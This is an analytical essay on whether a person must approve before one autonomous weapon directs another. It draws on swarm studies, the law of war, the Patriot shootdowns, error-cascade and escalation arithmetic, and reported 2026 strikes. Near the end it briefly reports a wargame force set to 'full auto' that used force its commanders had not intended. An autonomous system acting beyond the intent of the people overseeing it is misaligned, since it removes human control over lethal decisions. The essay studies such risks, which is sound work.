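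Engineers call the number of robots one person can manage fan-out. It is roughly the length of a robot's working cycle divided by the time in each cycle when the robot needs a person's attention. If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, the cycle is 100 seconds and one person can manage ten drones. Better autonomy raises fan-out by lengthening the time a drone can work alone, but it does not shorten the time a person needs to judge whether a vehicle is a lawful target.

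### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on fan-out comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The researchers studied two commanders in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. A commander wore a virtual-reality headset and chose tactics from a library, such as surveying a building, and software could pick the vehicles. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different ground and air vehicles, some of them simulated, during a two-hour shift.

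The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measures such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Over the twelve shifts they measured, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1%, reached the overload level. The share was 16% in the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when the commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for an audience of visitors. The longest overload that day lasted more than three and a half minutes. These figures may miss some strain because the headset could not track eye movements, so the researchers had to estimate visual workload with a model.

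However, the commanders did not approve attacks. Printed, barcode-like tags stood in for enemies, bystanders and bombs, and software looked up what each tag meant, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was a soldier. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system, and other people changed batteries, monitored safety and relayed instructions. The study is good evidence that one trained person can send out a hundred robots, but it provides almost no evidence on whether that person could judge all their targets.

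Some of its details suggest that judging them would be difficult. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to allocate vehicles and had to make every choice by hand. An officer approving a real attack would want live video, but the team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles kept dropping out of contact. During one network failure, the vehicles' position reports fell at least half a minute behind while the commander carried on issuing tasks. "We were flying blind", the commander said afterwards. An officer relying on such a display could approve an attack after the scene had changed.

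### Automation bias

Even an approver with plenty of time may accept a computer's answer without checking it properly, sometimes despite evidence that it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry noted that crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

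Experiments suggest that automation bias depends on how much a person knows about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result is only a rough guide to how trained officers would behave, but it suggests that a short introductory course could make approvers more likely to over-trust AI.

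The evidence from 2026 comes from a war rather than experiments. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts a US strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes the Maven software US forces were using, says there is no evidence its product was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

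No public account shows one weapon directing another at Minab, so a ban on weapons directing other weapons might not have prevented the strike. If old intelligence was the cause, giving the approver more time with the same file would not have helped much. The approval screen would have needed to show how old the intelligence was, and someone would have needed to get newer intelligence.

### When the link fails

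Nobody can approve, veto or revoke an attack over a failed radio link, so people have to decide in advance what the weapons will do if they lose contact. This decision matters because jamming is common in war. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists operations with poor or no communications as an expected use of autonomous weapons.

One option is to stop, which for a drone means holding fire and circling or landing. This best protects people near the target, but it lets an enemy with a jammer halt every attack, and a circling drone is easy to shoot down. Returning home saves the drone for another mission, though it may lead the enemy to the launch site. Continuing within the envelope keeps the attack going, but the drone then acts on increasingly outdated information that nobody can correct.

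The 2012 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost contact, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish attacking a truck the operator had selected, but could not start attacking another. The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, where the choice of default after losing contact matters most.

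When a networked weapon loses contact with the officer supervising it, its permission to direct other weapons should lapse before its other permissions. A drone in this position may still have a radio link to other drones, and it could keep sending them orders that no one can cancel. It makes sense to let the drone finish an attack that a person has specifically approved, until the approval expires, and then have it return to base. A ship's missile defences need a different default, because the crew could die if the defences hold fire.

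### Rushed approvals and the 2026 strike rates

Critics of approval gates sometimes argue that a decision made in seconds is a formality that gives an attack only the appearance of human control. The main example has become the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them.

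A strike rate alone doesn't show how carefully people approved the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work in parallel, and planners may choose a war's first targets long before it starts. With ten desks staffed around the clock, approvers would have had about 14 minutes for each target. One officer who spent 15 seconds on each could also have approved all thousand in just over four hours. To judge how careful the approvals were, an investigator would need to know how long each approver spent, what they saw and how often they refused.

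The replies to these reports mostly accept the claims about speed but dispute what speed achieves. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) argues that AI does not reduce the need for human judgement. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* credits AI with speeding up the kill chain, but says analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

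According to the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, the Pentagon has no rule requiring it to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. An officer can refuse one strike, but a fault in the data or software may affect hundreds of others that different officers are approving at the same time. Someone therefore also needs the authority to suspend a whole class of approvals, such as those for every target chosen using the same old map.

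The objection applies to many approvals as militaries might run them, but it doesn't show that approval is useless. In the talks that Varella summarises, the Interagency Institute warned that control can be meaningful only while the pace of operations stays within human limits. An approval gate can enforce that pace if the machines must wait for a decision, however long the queue, and if approvers can refuse or ask for a newer picture without justifying the delay. Some trucks would escape during the wait. A military that won't accept that loss would do better to take the time to set a narrow mission envelope than to ask an officer for a thousand hurried approvals.

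## The argument from legal and moral responsibility

An approval gate slows attacks and lets some targets escape, so a state that accepts one needs a good reason. One reason is that somebody must be responsible for every attack. Applied to weapons that direct other weapons, the argument runs as follows:

1. The law of war requires attackers to make certain judgements, and only people can make them.
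2. Those judgements must concern the attack that actually takes place.
3. When one weapon directs another, an attack can take place that no person considered.
4. A human must therefore approve before one weapon sends another to attack.

### Can only people make the judgements?

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I* (ICRC, 1977) places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Swedish research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) doubt that software can carry out these duties. A sensor can count the people near a truck, but no common unit exists for comparing their lives with the military advantage of destroying it. The comparison depends on values and on the particular situation, but a weapon works from target profiles and sensor data.

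Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reads the same article differently. He argues that it prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so a machine that did the analysis as well as a person would comply. He thinks the standard should be the best possible application of the law, not the best "humanly possible". He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

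Jensen is right that Article 57 never mentions human judgement, but "those who plan or decide" are people. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. The person keeps the duty even if a machine does the analysis. This supports a more modest premise, that a person must answer for the judgement and needs good grounds for relying on any machine that helps to make it. Jensen could probably accept this, since he thinks states may not field a weapon that cannot apply the rules. The United States now seems to go further than Jensen. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States argues in the GGE that existing law already demands human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions, though in March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human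 control".

The modest premise matters for networks because nobody can have good grounds for relying on a machine if they don't know it will take part. Software that allocates targets also makes choices that the law regulates. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between several targets for a similar military advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. An auction that scores drones only on distance and battery cannot apply this rule. A designer could add danger to civilians to the formula, which helps Jensen's case, but someone would still have to decide how many extra kilometres of flight to accept to avoid endangering a nearby house.

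The premise also has a moral version. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human dignity requires a moral agent to make decisions about people's lives, however accurate the machine. Someone who accepts this has reason to oppose autonomous weapons in general, but no special reason to bar one weapon from directing another, because a single drone that picks its own victim violates dignity just as much.

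### How specific must a judgement be?

Much of the protocol's wording suggests that a commander's careful judgements at launch are not always enough. Attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked". An object counts as a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a house may stop being a lawful target when the soldiers in it leave. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies after the decision to launch. A speaker at a roundtable in Sanremo, whose talk was published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), described precautions as a continuous duty that sometimes lasts into the attack itself. This duty falls on those with the authority and practical ability to act.

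However, modern attackers rarely make all these judgements themselves. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which bad weather hides the target from an F-16 pilot. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already checked the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. Ekelhof concludes that control in modern targeting is distributed among many people.

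Her example is a good answer to the view that the last person in the chain must judge everything. But it doesn't refute the second premise, because the targeting cell examined the same target that the pilot bombed. An attack can be lawful when different people make different parts of the judgement, as long as all the parts concern that attack.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. Boulanin and colleagues think that an attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because it then directly endangers everything in its area that fits its target profile. On another view, the attack starts when the weapon detects or selects a target. If a drone searches for six hours and hits five trucks, it has made one attack on the first view and perhaps five on the second. The first view requires the commander to judge in advance everything that could happen during the six hours, although it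 seems more lenient because the commander did decide on that single attack.

Neither view is easy to apply to a network of weapons. An officer may launch a munition in the morning to guard a road, and that afternoon the munition may act on a command from another machine. It is unclear whether this continues the morning's attack, belongs to the other machine's attack, or starts a new one.

Under the protocol, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. A drone that attacked each truck in the town individually might not break this rule. But the reasoning behind the rule suggests that one judgement shouldn't cover several targets that each have different civilians nearby.

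Boulanin and colleagues say that users need reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects and the ability to limit them. This is a sensible test, and approving a bounded operation can meet it over empty desert or on a short mission over open sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch government's approach of placing human control in the planning stage, because it deals poorly with targets that appear during a mission, especially among civilians. A commander's approval provides no grounds for thinking an attack lawful if it takes place outside the area the commander assessed.

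### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Armies have always made attacks that their senior commanders never considered. When a general orders a brigade to clear a valley, a lieutenant may decide to shell a particular house that the general never thought about. Article 57 applies to the lieutenant too. When states negotiated the protocol, Switzerland worried that the wording would burden junior officers and said it would read the duties as concerning only the high command. The official commentary, which Jensen quotes, records that a very large majority wanted to cover junior officers as well, since they may face such decisions in close combat.

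If a drone chooses the house, no one at the lieutenant's level has made that decision. Spadaro cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that a commander can pass the duty to another responsible person and must then supervise that person. A weapon is not a responsible person, so a commander cannot pass the duty to it.

A lieutenant ordered to attack a house can refuse if the order is unlawful, or report back that there are children inside. A drone can reject an order only on grounds that its designers anticipated. It does not understand what makes an order unlawful, and no court can punish it for obeying. Soldiers have often carried out unlawful orders, but the threat of punishment gives them a reason to refuse, and investigators can ask them afterwards what they knew.

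Command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, depends on this difference. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists the doctrine's three elements: there was a superior and a subordinate, the superior knew or should have known of the crimes, and the superior failed to take reasonable measures against them.

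Some scholars would treat an autonomous weapon as the subordinate, since its commander can withdraw it, replace it or confine it to an area. Spadaro replies that this is true of any weapon. The International Criminal Court's tests for effective control over subordinates include the power to promote and discipline them, which makes no sense for a drone. A commander also has a duty to punish offenders or refer them for prosecution, and nobody can prosecute a machine. Command responsibility also requires an underlying crime, and a machine cannot form the intent that a war crime requires.

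### Two weapons near a town

Suppose two allied states, A and B, connect their weapons to one network. A commander from A authorises an armed drone to attack rocket launchers on an uninhabited dry lake bed for six hours. An officer from B has launched a munition that circles three kilometres from a town, waiting for an operator to name a target. The network's software treats an order from any allied machine as though an operator had named the target.

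In the fourth hour, a launcher leaves the lake bed and parks beside the town's bus station. The drone is not allowed to follow, so it sends the munition an attack order containing a position and a label. Flying at 150 km/h, the munition takes 72 seconds to arrive. It uses its camera to confirm that the vehicle is a rocket launcher, then dives. The explosion destroys the launcher and kills 14 people waiting for a bus. In this scenario, any reasonable commander who had seen the queue would have judged the harm excessive.

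The launcher was a lawful target, and the drone stayed within its area. The failure was that nobody weighed the value of destroying the launcher against the harm to the people beside it.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Commander in A | The lake bed was empty, and the drone could contact allied weapons | Barred the drone from sending orders about targets outside the lake bed |
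| Operator in B | The munition was near a town and accepted allied orders | Cancelled within 72 seconds, if the screen showed both the order and the queue |
| Programmer | An order contained only a position and a label | Made each order carry the sender's limits, so that the munition would reject targets outside them |
| State A | Its drone could send orders to B's weapons | Told B what the drone did and did not check |
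| State B | Its munition would obey A's machines | Required one of its own officers to approve each order from A |

Each of them could have prevented the deaths, but perhaps only the operator could have foreseen them. Devitt lists the usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person was free to decide, knew enough, was capable of making the decision and could reasonably foresee its consequences. The commander was free and capable, but had assessed a location where there were no civilians. One could still blame the commander for failing to foresee that the launcher might move, but carelessness is a much less serious charge than knowingly killing civilians.

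Probably no one would be criminally liable. The Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, and on these facts no one had that knowledge. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, concludes that commanders, programmers and manufacturers are directly liable only if they wilfully contributed to the crime. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* lists other forms of liability, such as instigation and aiding and abetting, but these also depend on what the accused knew or intended. Command responsibility does not apply either, because no subordinate committed a crime. Lawyers call this an accountability gap, which the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* describes as the failure of existing law to attribute responsibility for violations by autonomous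 systems.

Small changes to the facts would close the gap. If the operator had watched the queue on a screen for a minute and let the attack continue, the operator might be guilty, and so might a superior who knew operators did this. If the commander had ignored reports that the drone was sending orders about targets outside its area, a prosecutor could at least argue recklessness.

The gap also may not be unique to machines. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics overstate it and compares it with the law's treatment of human mistakes. A pilot who honestly mistakes a bus for an army truck usually commits no war crime either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, agrees that accidents are not war crimes when the people involved had neither intent nor knowledge. This weakens any argument that rests only on punishment.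 But investigators can at least examine the pilot's decision about that vehicle, whereas no person made such a decision at the bus station.

The states' own responsibility does not depend on anyone's guilt. Under the protocol, a state answers for acts by members of its armed forces, but here a machine of A's sent the order to a machine of B's. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines theories on which a strike could count as the weapon's own act. It seems more sensible to look for a human act, but there are at least two candidates: A launched the drone with permission to send orders, and B set the munition to obey them, so each state could blame the other.

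An approval gate at B's end would have given one officer the duty and the authority to look at the bus station. It could also have made that officer a scapegoat. If the screen showed only "rocket launcher confirmed" and a countdown, the officer would be formally to blame and could be prosecuted without having had a real chance to prevent the deaths, and the attack would be no more carefully considered. Spadaro points out that blame presupposes that the person could have avoided the wrong. According to the Lieber Institute's 2026 article, operators of Israel's Lavender targeting system in Gaza spent as little as twenty seconds on each suggested target and often acted as a rubber stamp.

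### Distributed agency

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that decisions emerge from the interaction between people and machines, often in several places and across networked systems, rather than each being made by one or the other. She calls this distributed agency. Ekelhof's distributed control mainly concerns how people divide the work on a target. Bode's claim goes further because it includes how machines shape what those people notice and consider.

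The claim that "no person considered the attack" is therefore a little too simple in the town case. People chose the training images for "rocket launcher", decided what an order would contain and connected the two networks. Each choice helped determine what happened at the bus station, though none was a judgement about the people there. The third premise still holds if it refers to that judgement.

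Bode's account is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. She warns that a person at the end of the process may give only the appearance of control, and that focusing on this person draws attention away from earlier stages such as data preparation. This is a reason to put people in charge of those stages as well, but it does not justify leaving out the final check, because better training images alone would not have revealed who was waiting for a bus.

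### Reviewing a weapon whose partners change

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The review normally takes place before the weapon enters service. Reviewers of the munition might have found that it recognises launchers reliably and that a trained operator can judge the surroundings. Both findings would be correct, but the second is no longer relevant once another machine can name the target.

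Reviewing every combination quickly becomes impractical as weapon types are added. A force with 20 types of connected weapon has 1,140 possible groups of three and 190 possible pairs, or 380 if reviewers separately check each type in a pair directing the other. A software update to one type would affect 19 of the 190 pairs.

Jensen notes that reviewers can repeat the process for weapons that change or learn on the battlefield. That helps when a weapon changes over weeks, but a network may link a weapon to a new partner mid-mission, when no lawyer has time to start a review. Reviewers could instead examine which machines may send the weapon orders, what evidence each order must include and which checks the weapon repeats on receiving it, then approve the weapon only for partners that meet those conditions. Such a review would have caught the fault in the town case, because the munition accepted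 orders with no information about civilians.

The review is harder when allies are involved. Under Article 36, each state applies the rules that bind it, so A and B could reach different conclusions about the same pair of weapons. Each may also refuse to show the other its software. The United States is not a party and reviews weapons under its own policy. Jensen admits that states do not always strictly observe the duty to review weapons.

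### Does command responsibility already cover the network?

The best reply to the whole argument is that existing law already holds whoever deployed the network responsible. A commander who releases weapons that can direct one another has decided on an attack and must take precautions, including finding out what the weapons can do together and setting suitable limits. On this view, it doesn't matter that a weapon is not a subordinate, because commanders answer for their own decisions. Jensen extends the duty to senior commanders and to those who develop, review and approve the weapons, and concludes that no accountability gap remains. The United States takes a similar position in the GGE. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, would use the doctrine of command responsibility as a model for defining meaningful human control.

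The reply is also strong because responsibility does not have to mean a criminal trial. Jensen cites Laura Dickinson, a law professor who recommends administrative accountability: inquiries, sanctions on individuals and changes to how an organisation works. None of these requires proof of intent. An inquiry into the bus station could lead to the commander's removal, retraining for the operators and a new format for the orders within weeks.

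This reply seems right for a single commander who launches a known group of weapons within narrow mission limits. A further approval each time one weapon directs another would add little to responsibility. But Jensen stretches the phrase "plan or decide upon an attack" a long way when he applies it to developers. A programmer who wrote the order format three years earlier did not plan an attack on a launcher at a bus station, even if the work was careless.

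The reply also assumes that someone deployed the network. In the town case, A's commander deployed a drone and B's officer deployed a munition. The combination that killed 14 people formed in the fourth hour, when one machine contacted the other. Each of them took precautions for one weapon, and it is hard to say which of the two officers should have taken precautions for both.

Even if a court could identify the right commander, prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge or fault. For military commanders, the Rome Statute's test is whether they knew or should have known of their forces' crimes. Civilian superiors, such as the head of a contractor's support team, have more protection because Article 28, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, requires that they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. Justice in Conflict adds that commanders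 often lack technical expertise, and the more surprising a network's behaviour is, the easier it is to plead ignorance.

Some commentators would remove this defence through strict liability, which holds people liable without proof of fault. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) rejects that solution. Spadaro also thinks it unfair to punish people for what they could not prevent, and fears that doing so would damage the moral standing of international criminal law. Crootof would instead make states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons, much as a company pays for harm done by a dangerous product. That would compensate the families in the town without convicting anyone, though A and B would still have to agree on how much each should pay.

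Prosecution, inquiries and compensation all come after the attack. They may make commanders more careful next time, but only the duty to cancel can stop an attack under way. At the bus station, that duty could have saved lives only in the 72 seconds before impact, and only if someone with the power to cancel knew about the order and could see the queue.

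## The argument from chain reactions and escalation

In the town case, a single order killed 14 people and the chain ended there. Supporters of approval gates also fear chains that keep going, because one machine's mistake misleads the next or because an attack makes the enemy's machines fire back. Their argument has three premises:

1. When weapons direct one another, an error in one can spread to the others.
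2. The error can spread faster than people can react.
3. An approval gate slows the spread or stops it.

The argument is about safety, so it would still matter if lawyers solved every problem of responsibility. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, has set out much of the case for it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he assumes that an autonomous weapon can usually attack lawfully, and asks how much harm it could do after a failure before a person corrected it. He calls this its damage potential, which grows with the weapon's explosive power, speed, range and ammunition, and with the time a person takes to intervene.

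Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that can circle for more than two hours and dives into a radar when it finds one, can hit at most one wrong target. A reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. A weapon that directs others can use up their ammunition as well as its own. A faulty drone with two missiles can fire both at the wrong targets, but if it also directs fifty similar drones, together they can fire 102.

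### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose machines pass a target along through five hand-overs, each of which is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, all five hand-overs are right 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. At least one is wrong in the other 23% of cases, compared with 5% for a single hand-over.

This calculation is often too pessimistic because it assumes that any mistake spoils the result and that no later machine corrects it. If the scout reports the truck 30 metres from its true position, the attack drone will probably still find it. If the scout mislabels a school bus as a military truck, an attack drone with a good camera may reject the target, but a machine that only relays the scout's label can't correct the mistake.

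Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, describes a chain of roughly this kind in a simulated attack on an enemy ship, which the US Air Force's chief of staff presented at the 2019 Dubai Airshow. A satellite spotted the ship, the data went to surveillance aircraft and command systems, and a Navy destroyer received the task of firing a missile. The only human decision left was whether to fire. Sauer worries that even this person might let an error through, and that nothing would stop the error if no person were involved.

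How much human approval helps depends on how well the approver recognises mistakes. In the five-machine chain, an officer who approves every correct attack and refuses four out of five mistaken ones would cut the share of cases that end in a mistaken attack from 23% to about 4.5%. An officer who refuses only one in five mistaken attacks would cut it to 18%.

### When machines share the same fault

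Machines of the same type usually run the same software, so their errors are not independent. Suppose all five machines use one image-recognition program, and it mistakes a certain kind of bus for a military truck at dusk. If the scout makes this mistake, the other four probably will too. If the five always succeed or fail together, the whole chain is right 95% of the time, compared with 77% if their errors were independent. But comparing the machines' outputs would not reveal an error, because all five would make the same one.

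A shared fault is more worrying across a whole force. Suppose 100 drones each assess one vehicle every evening, and each has a 5% chance of error. If the errors are independent, about five drones go wrong on a typical evening, and more than 15 go wrong on fewer than one evening in 10,000. If one shared fault causes all the errors, no drone goes wrong on about 95 evenings out of 100, and all 100 drones go wrong on the other five. The average is still five errors an evening, but a commander could see weeks without an error before every drone goes wrong at once.

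Faults of this kind get through testing. When eight F-22 fighters first flew across the International Date Line, all their computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre puts the error rate for very carefully tested software at 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would contain at least 2,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless.

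Scharre contrasts this with people, who make mistakes in different ways, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same error at once. This is a good reason to put people between machines, but it assumes that those people have separate information. Ten officers who use the same outdated map may all approve an attack on the same school.

### When one attack sets off another

An attack can lead to further attacks even if the network relays every message accurately. Suppose a drone blows up an ammunition truck, and a nearby sensor classifies the blast as enemy artillery. The sensor sends the position to a rocket launcher, which fires. A second sensor then detects the explosions from the rockets.

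If each attack triggers *r* further attacks on average, the expected total, including the first, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1.

| Further attacks per attack (*r*) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit |

A small change in *r* matters a great deal when *r* is close to 1. The model assumes that *r* stays constant and that targets and ammunition never run out. In a real battle they would run out, so "no finite limit" means that the chain may continue until something outside the model stops it.

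Chains can also die out by themselves when the average is above 1. If the number of further attacks follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random variation, about 69% of chains with *r* = 1.2 die out. The chains in three trials would all die out about a third of the time, so a few successful tests would be weak evidence that the network was safe.

Suppose human approvers refuse half the requests for further attacks. Then *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the expected total becomes 2.5. To bring *r* below 1, they must refuse more than one request in six. If they accept 95%, *r* only falls to 1.14, and the chains still grow on average, though waiting for approval slows them down.

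Refusing half the requests at random would be a bad policy, however, because *r* counts every attack, including those a commander wants. For example, a strike on one truck may reveal the rest of a convoy, which the commander may also want to attack. The gate is useful only if the approver mostly refuses the mistaken attacks.

The same mathematics applies to two opposing forces. Suppose that, on average, each attack by side A provokes 0.8 attacks by side B, and each attack by B provokes 1.5 by A. A full exchange multiplies A's attacks by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the fighting grows. If A adds a gate that lets through half of its counter-attacks, the multiplier falls to 0.6. One mistaken attack by A then leads to an expected total of 2.5 attacks by A and 2 by B, even though B has changed nothing. One side's gate can therefore contain an accidental exchange, unless the other side responds to the restraint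 by attacking more.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in Iraq provide the best-documented evidence from combat. In the shootdown of the British Tornado, by Scharre's account, three safeguards failed together. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, the system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves failed, and the operator accepted the software's classification and authorised the shot. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, add that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Broader criteria make the system less likely to miss a missile but more likely to mistake a friendly jet for one.

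After this accident, the army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April 2003 one battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from electromagnetic interference, perhaps because the army had arranged its radars in an unusual way. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, this also authorised it to fire, and it did. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile went for that aircraft.

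Scharre says the battery that hit the Tornado was in a semi-autonomous mode, while Bode and Watts say US Patriots operated in automatic mode during the war. In both accounts, the operators could have stopped the shot at the Tornado. The F/A-18 case is a clearer warning about automatic mode, because the operator may not have realised that "ready" meant "fire". An approval gate therefore needs a command that does nothing except approve the attack.

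These accidents only partly support the first premise. A false track led to a real launch, but within one weapon system, and neither accident is known to have involved one weapon ordering another to attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so speed mattered less than might be expected, and automation bias was also a cause.

Scharre argues that people still prevented something worse, because they could stop the system once they saw it was failing. The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. A version without operators might have repeated the Tornado mistake many times. This seems plausible because, with 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 coalition flights, Patriots had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 200 errors over two million encounters.

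The Patriot crews could also disable their weapon by hand (Defense One, 2015), whereas the operator of a drone network might have only a software "kill switch".

### The flash crash and the limits of the comparison

Financial markets offer a clearer example of machines reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 10% within minutes. The US regulators' explanation, as Scharre summarises it, is that a program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it, driving prices down. Other researchers dispute this account, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market.

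Each program may have done exactly what its designers intended. The argument's first premise is therefore too narrow, because a chain reaction can start without an error when two sets of rules that are each sensible on their own interact for the first time.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives a slower example. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Such a loop needs only one program that charges slightly less than its rival, say 1%, and another that charges 25% more. Each round then raises the price by about 24%. The rise took weeks, and either seller could have stopped it at any time had they checked the price, so slowing a chain down does not help if nobody is watching it.

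During the flash crash, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices steadied. Regulators later added "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a share whose price falls too fast. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre compares a human approver to a circuit breaker because both separate one event from the next. But the market's circuit breakers are automatic and nobody approves each trade, so the flash crash is better evidence for automatic pauses than for human approval.

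Pausing a war is also much harder than pausing trading. An exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it, but Altmann and Sauer note that no such authority exists over states. Pausing is also more dangerous in war, because a ship that stops firing may be sunk, while a trader loses money. And an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade afterwards, which is impossible with an attack.

### Opposing swarms

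Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two states have placed swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of an attack in a fraction of a second, by evading or by striking back before it loses its drones. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the shooting. The two states can't test in advance how their swarms would interact, because neither will give the other access to its swarm.

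A swarm can start the exchange only if its designers have set it to counter-attack rather than just evade. They may prefer counter-attack if they expect to lose the drones otherwise. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, sees this "use-them-or-lose-them" pressure as a particular danger between nuclear powers.

Altmann and Sauer accept that swarms need not cause escalation. The mechanism they describe would not apply against an enemy without such weapons. It would also be weaker if the swarms were far apart, since each would have more time to verify its sensor data.

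If two swarms fought by accident, their governments could still decide to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities, the forces that let a state retaliate after a nuclear attack. A clash between small drones does not threaten those forces. Altmann and Sauer answer that swarms might one day attack missile submarines, antennas and command systems, and that merely believing this was possible would make governments more nervous. Their case for nuclear danger is therefore strongest for swarms near such targets. Two swarms over a disputed reef would be more likely to start a local fight that neither government ordered.

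### Wargames and AI agents

In a wargame, people play out an imagined conflict while organisers work out the results of their moves. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports a wargame in which the speed of autonomous forces led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their forces were to show resolve. According to Sauer, who quotes from the exercise, one force set to "full auto" reacted violently to a situation in which its human commanders had not intended to use force.

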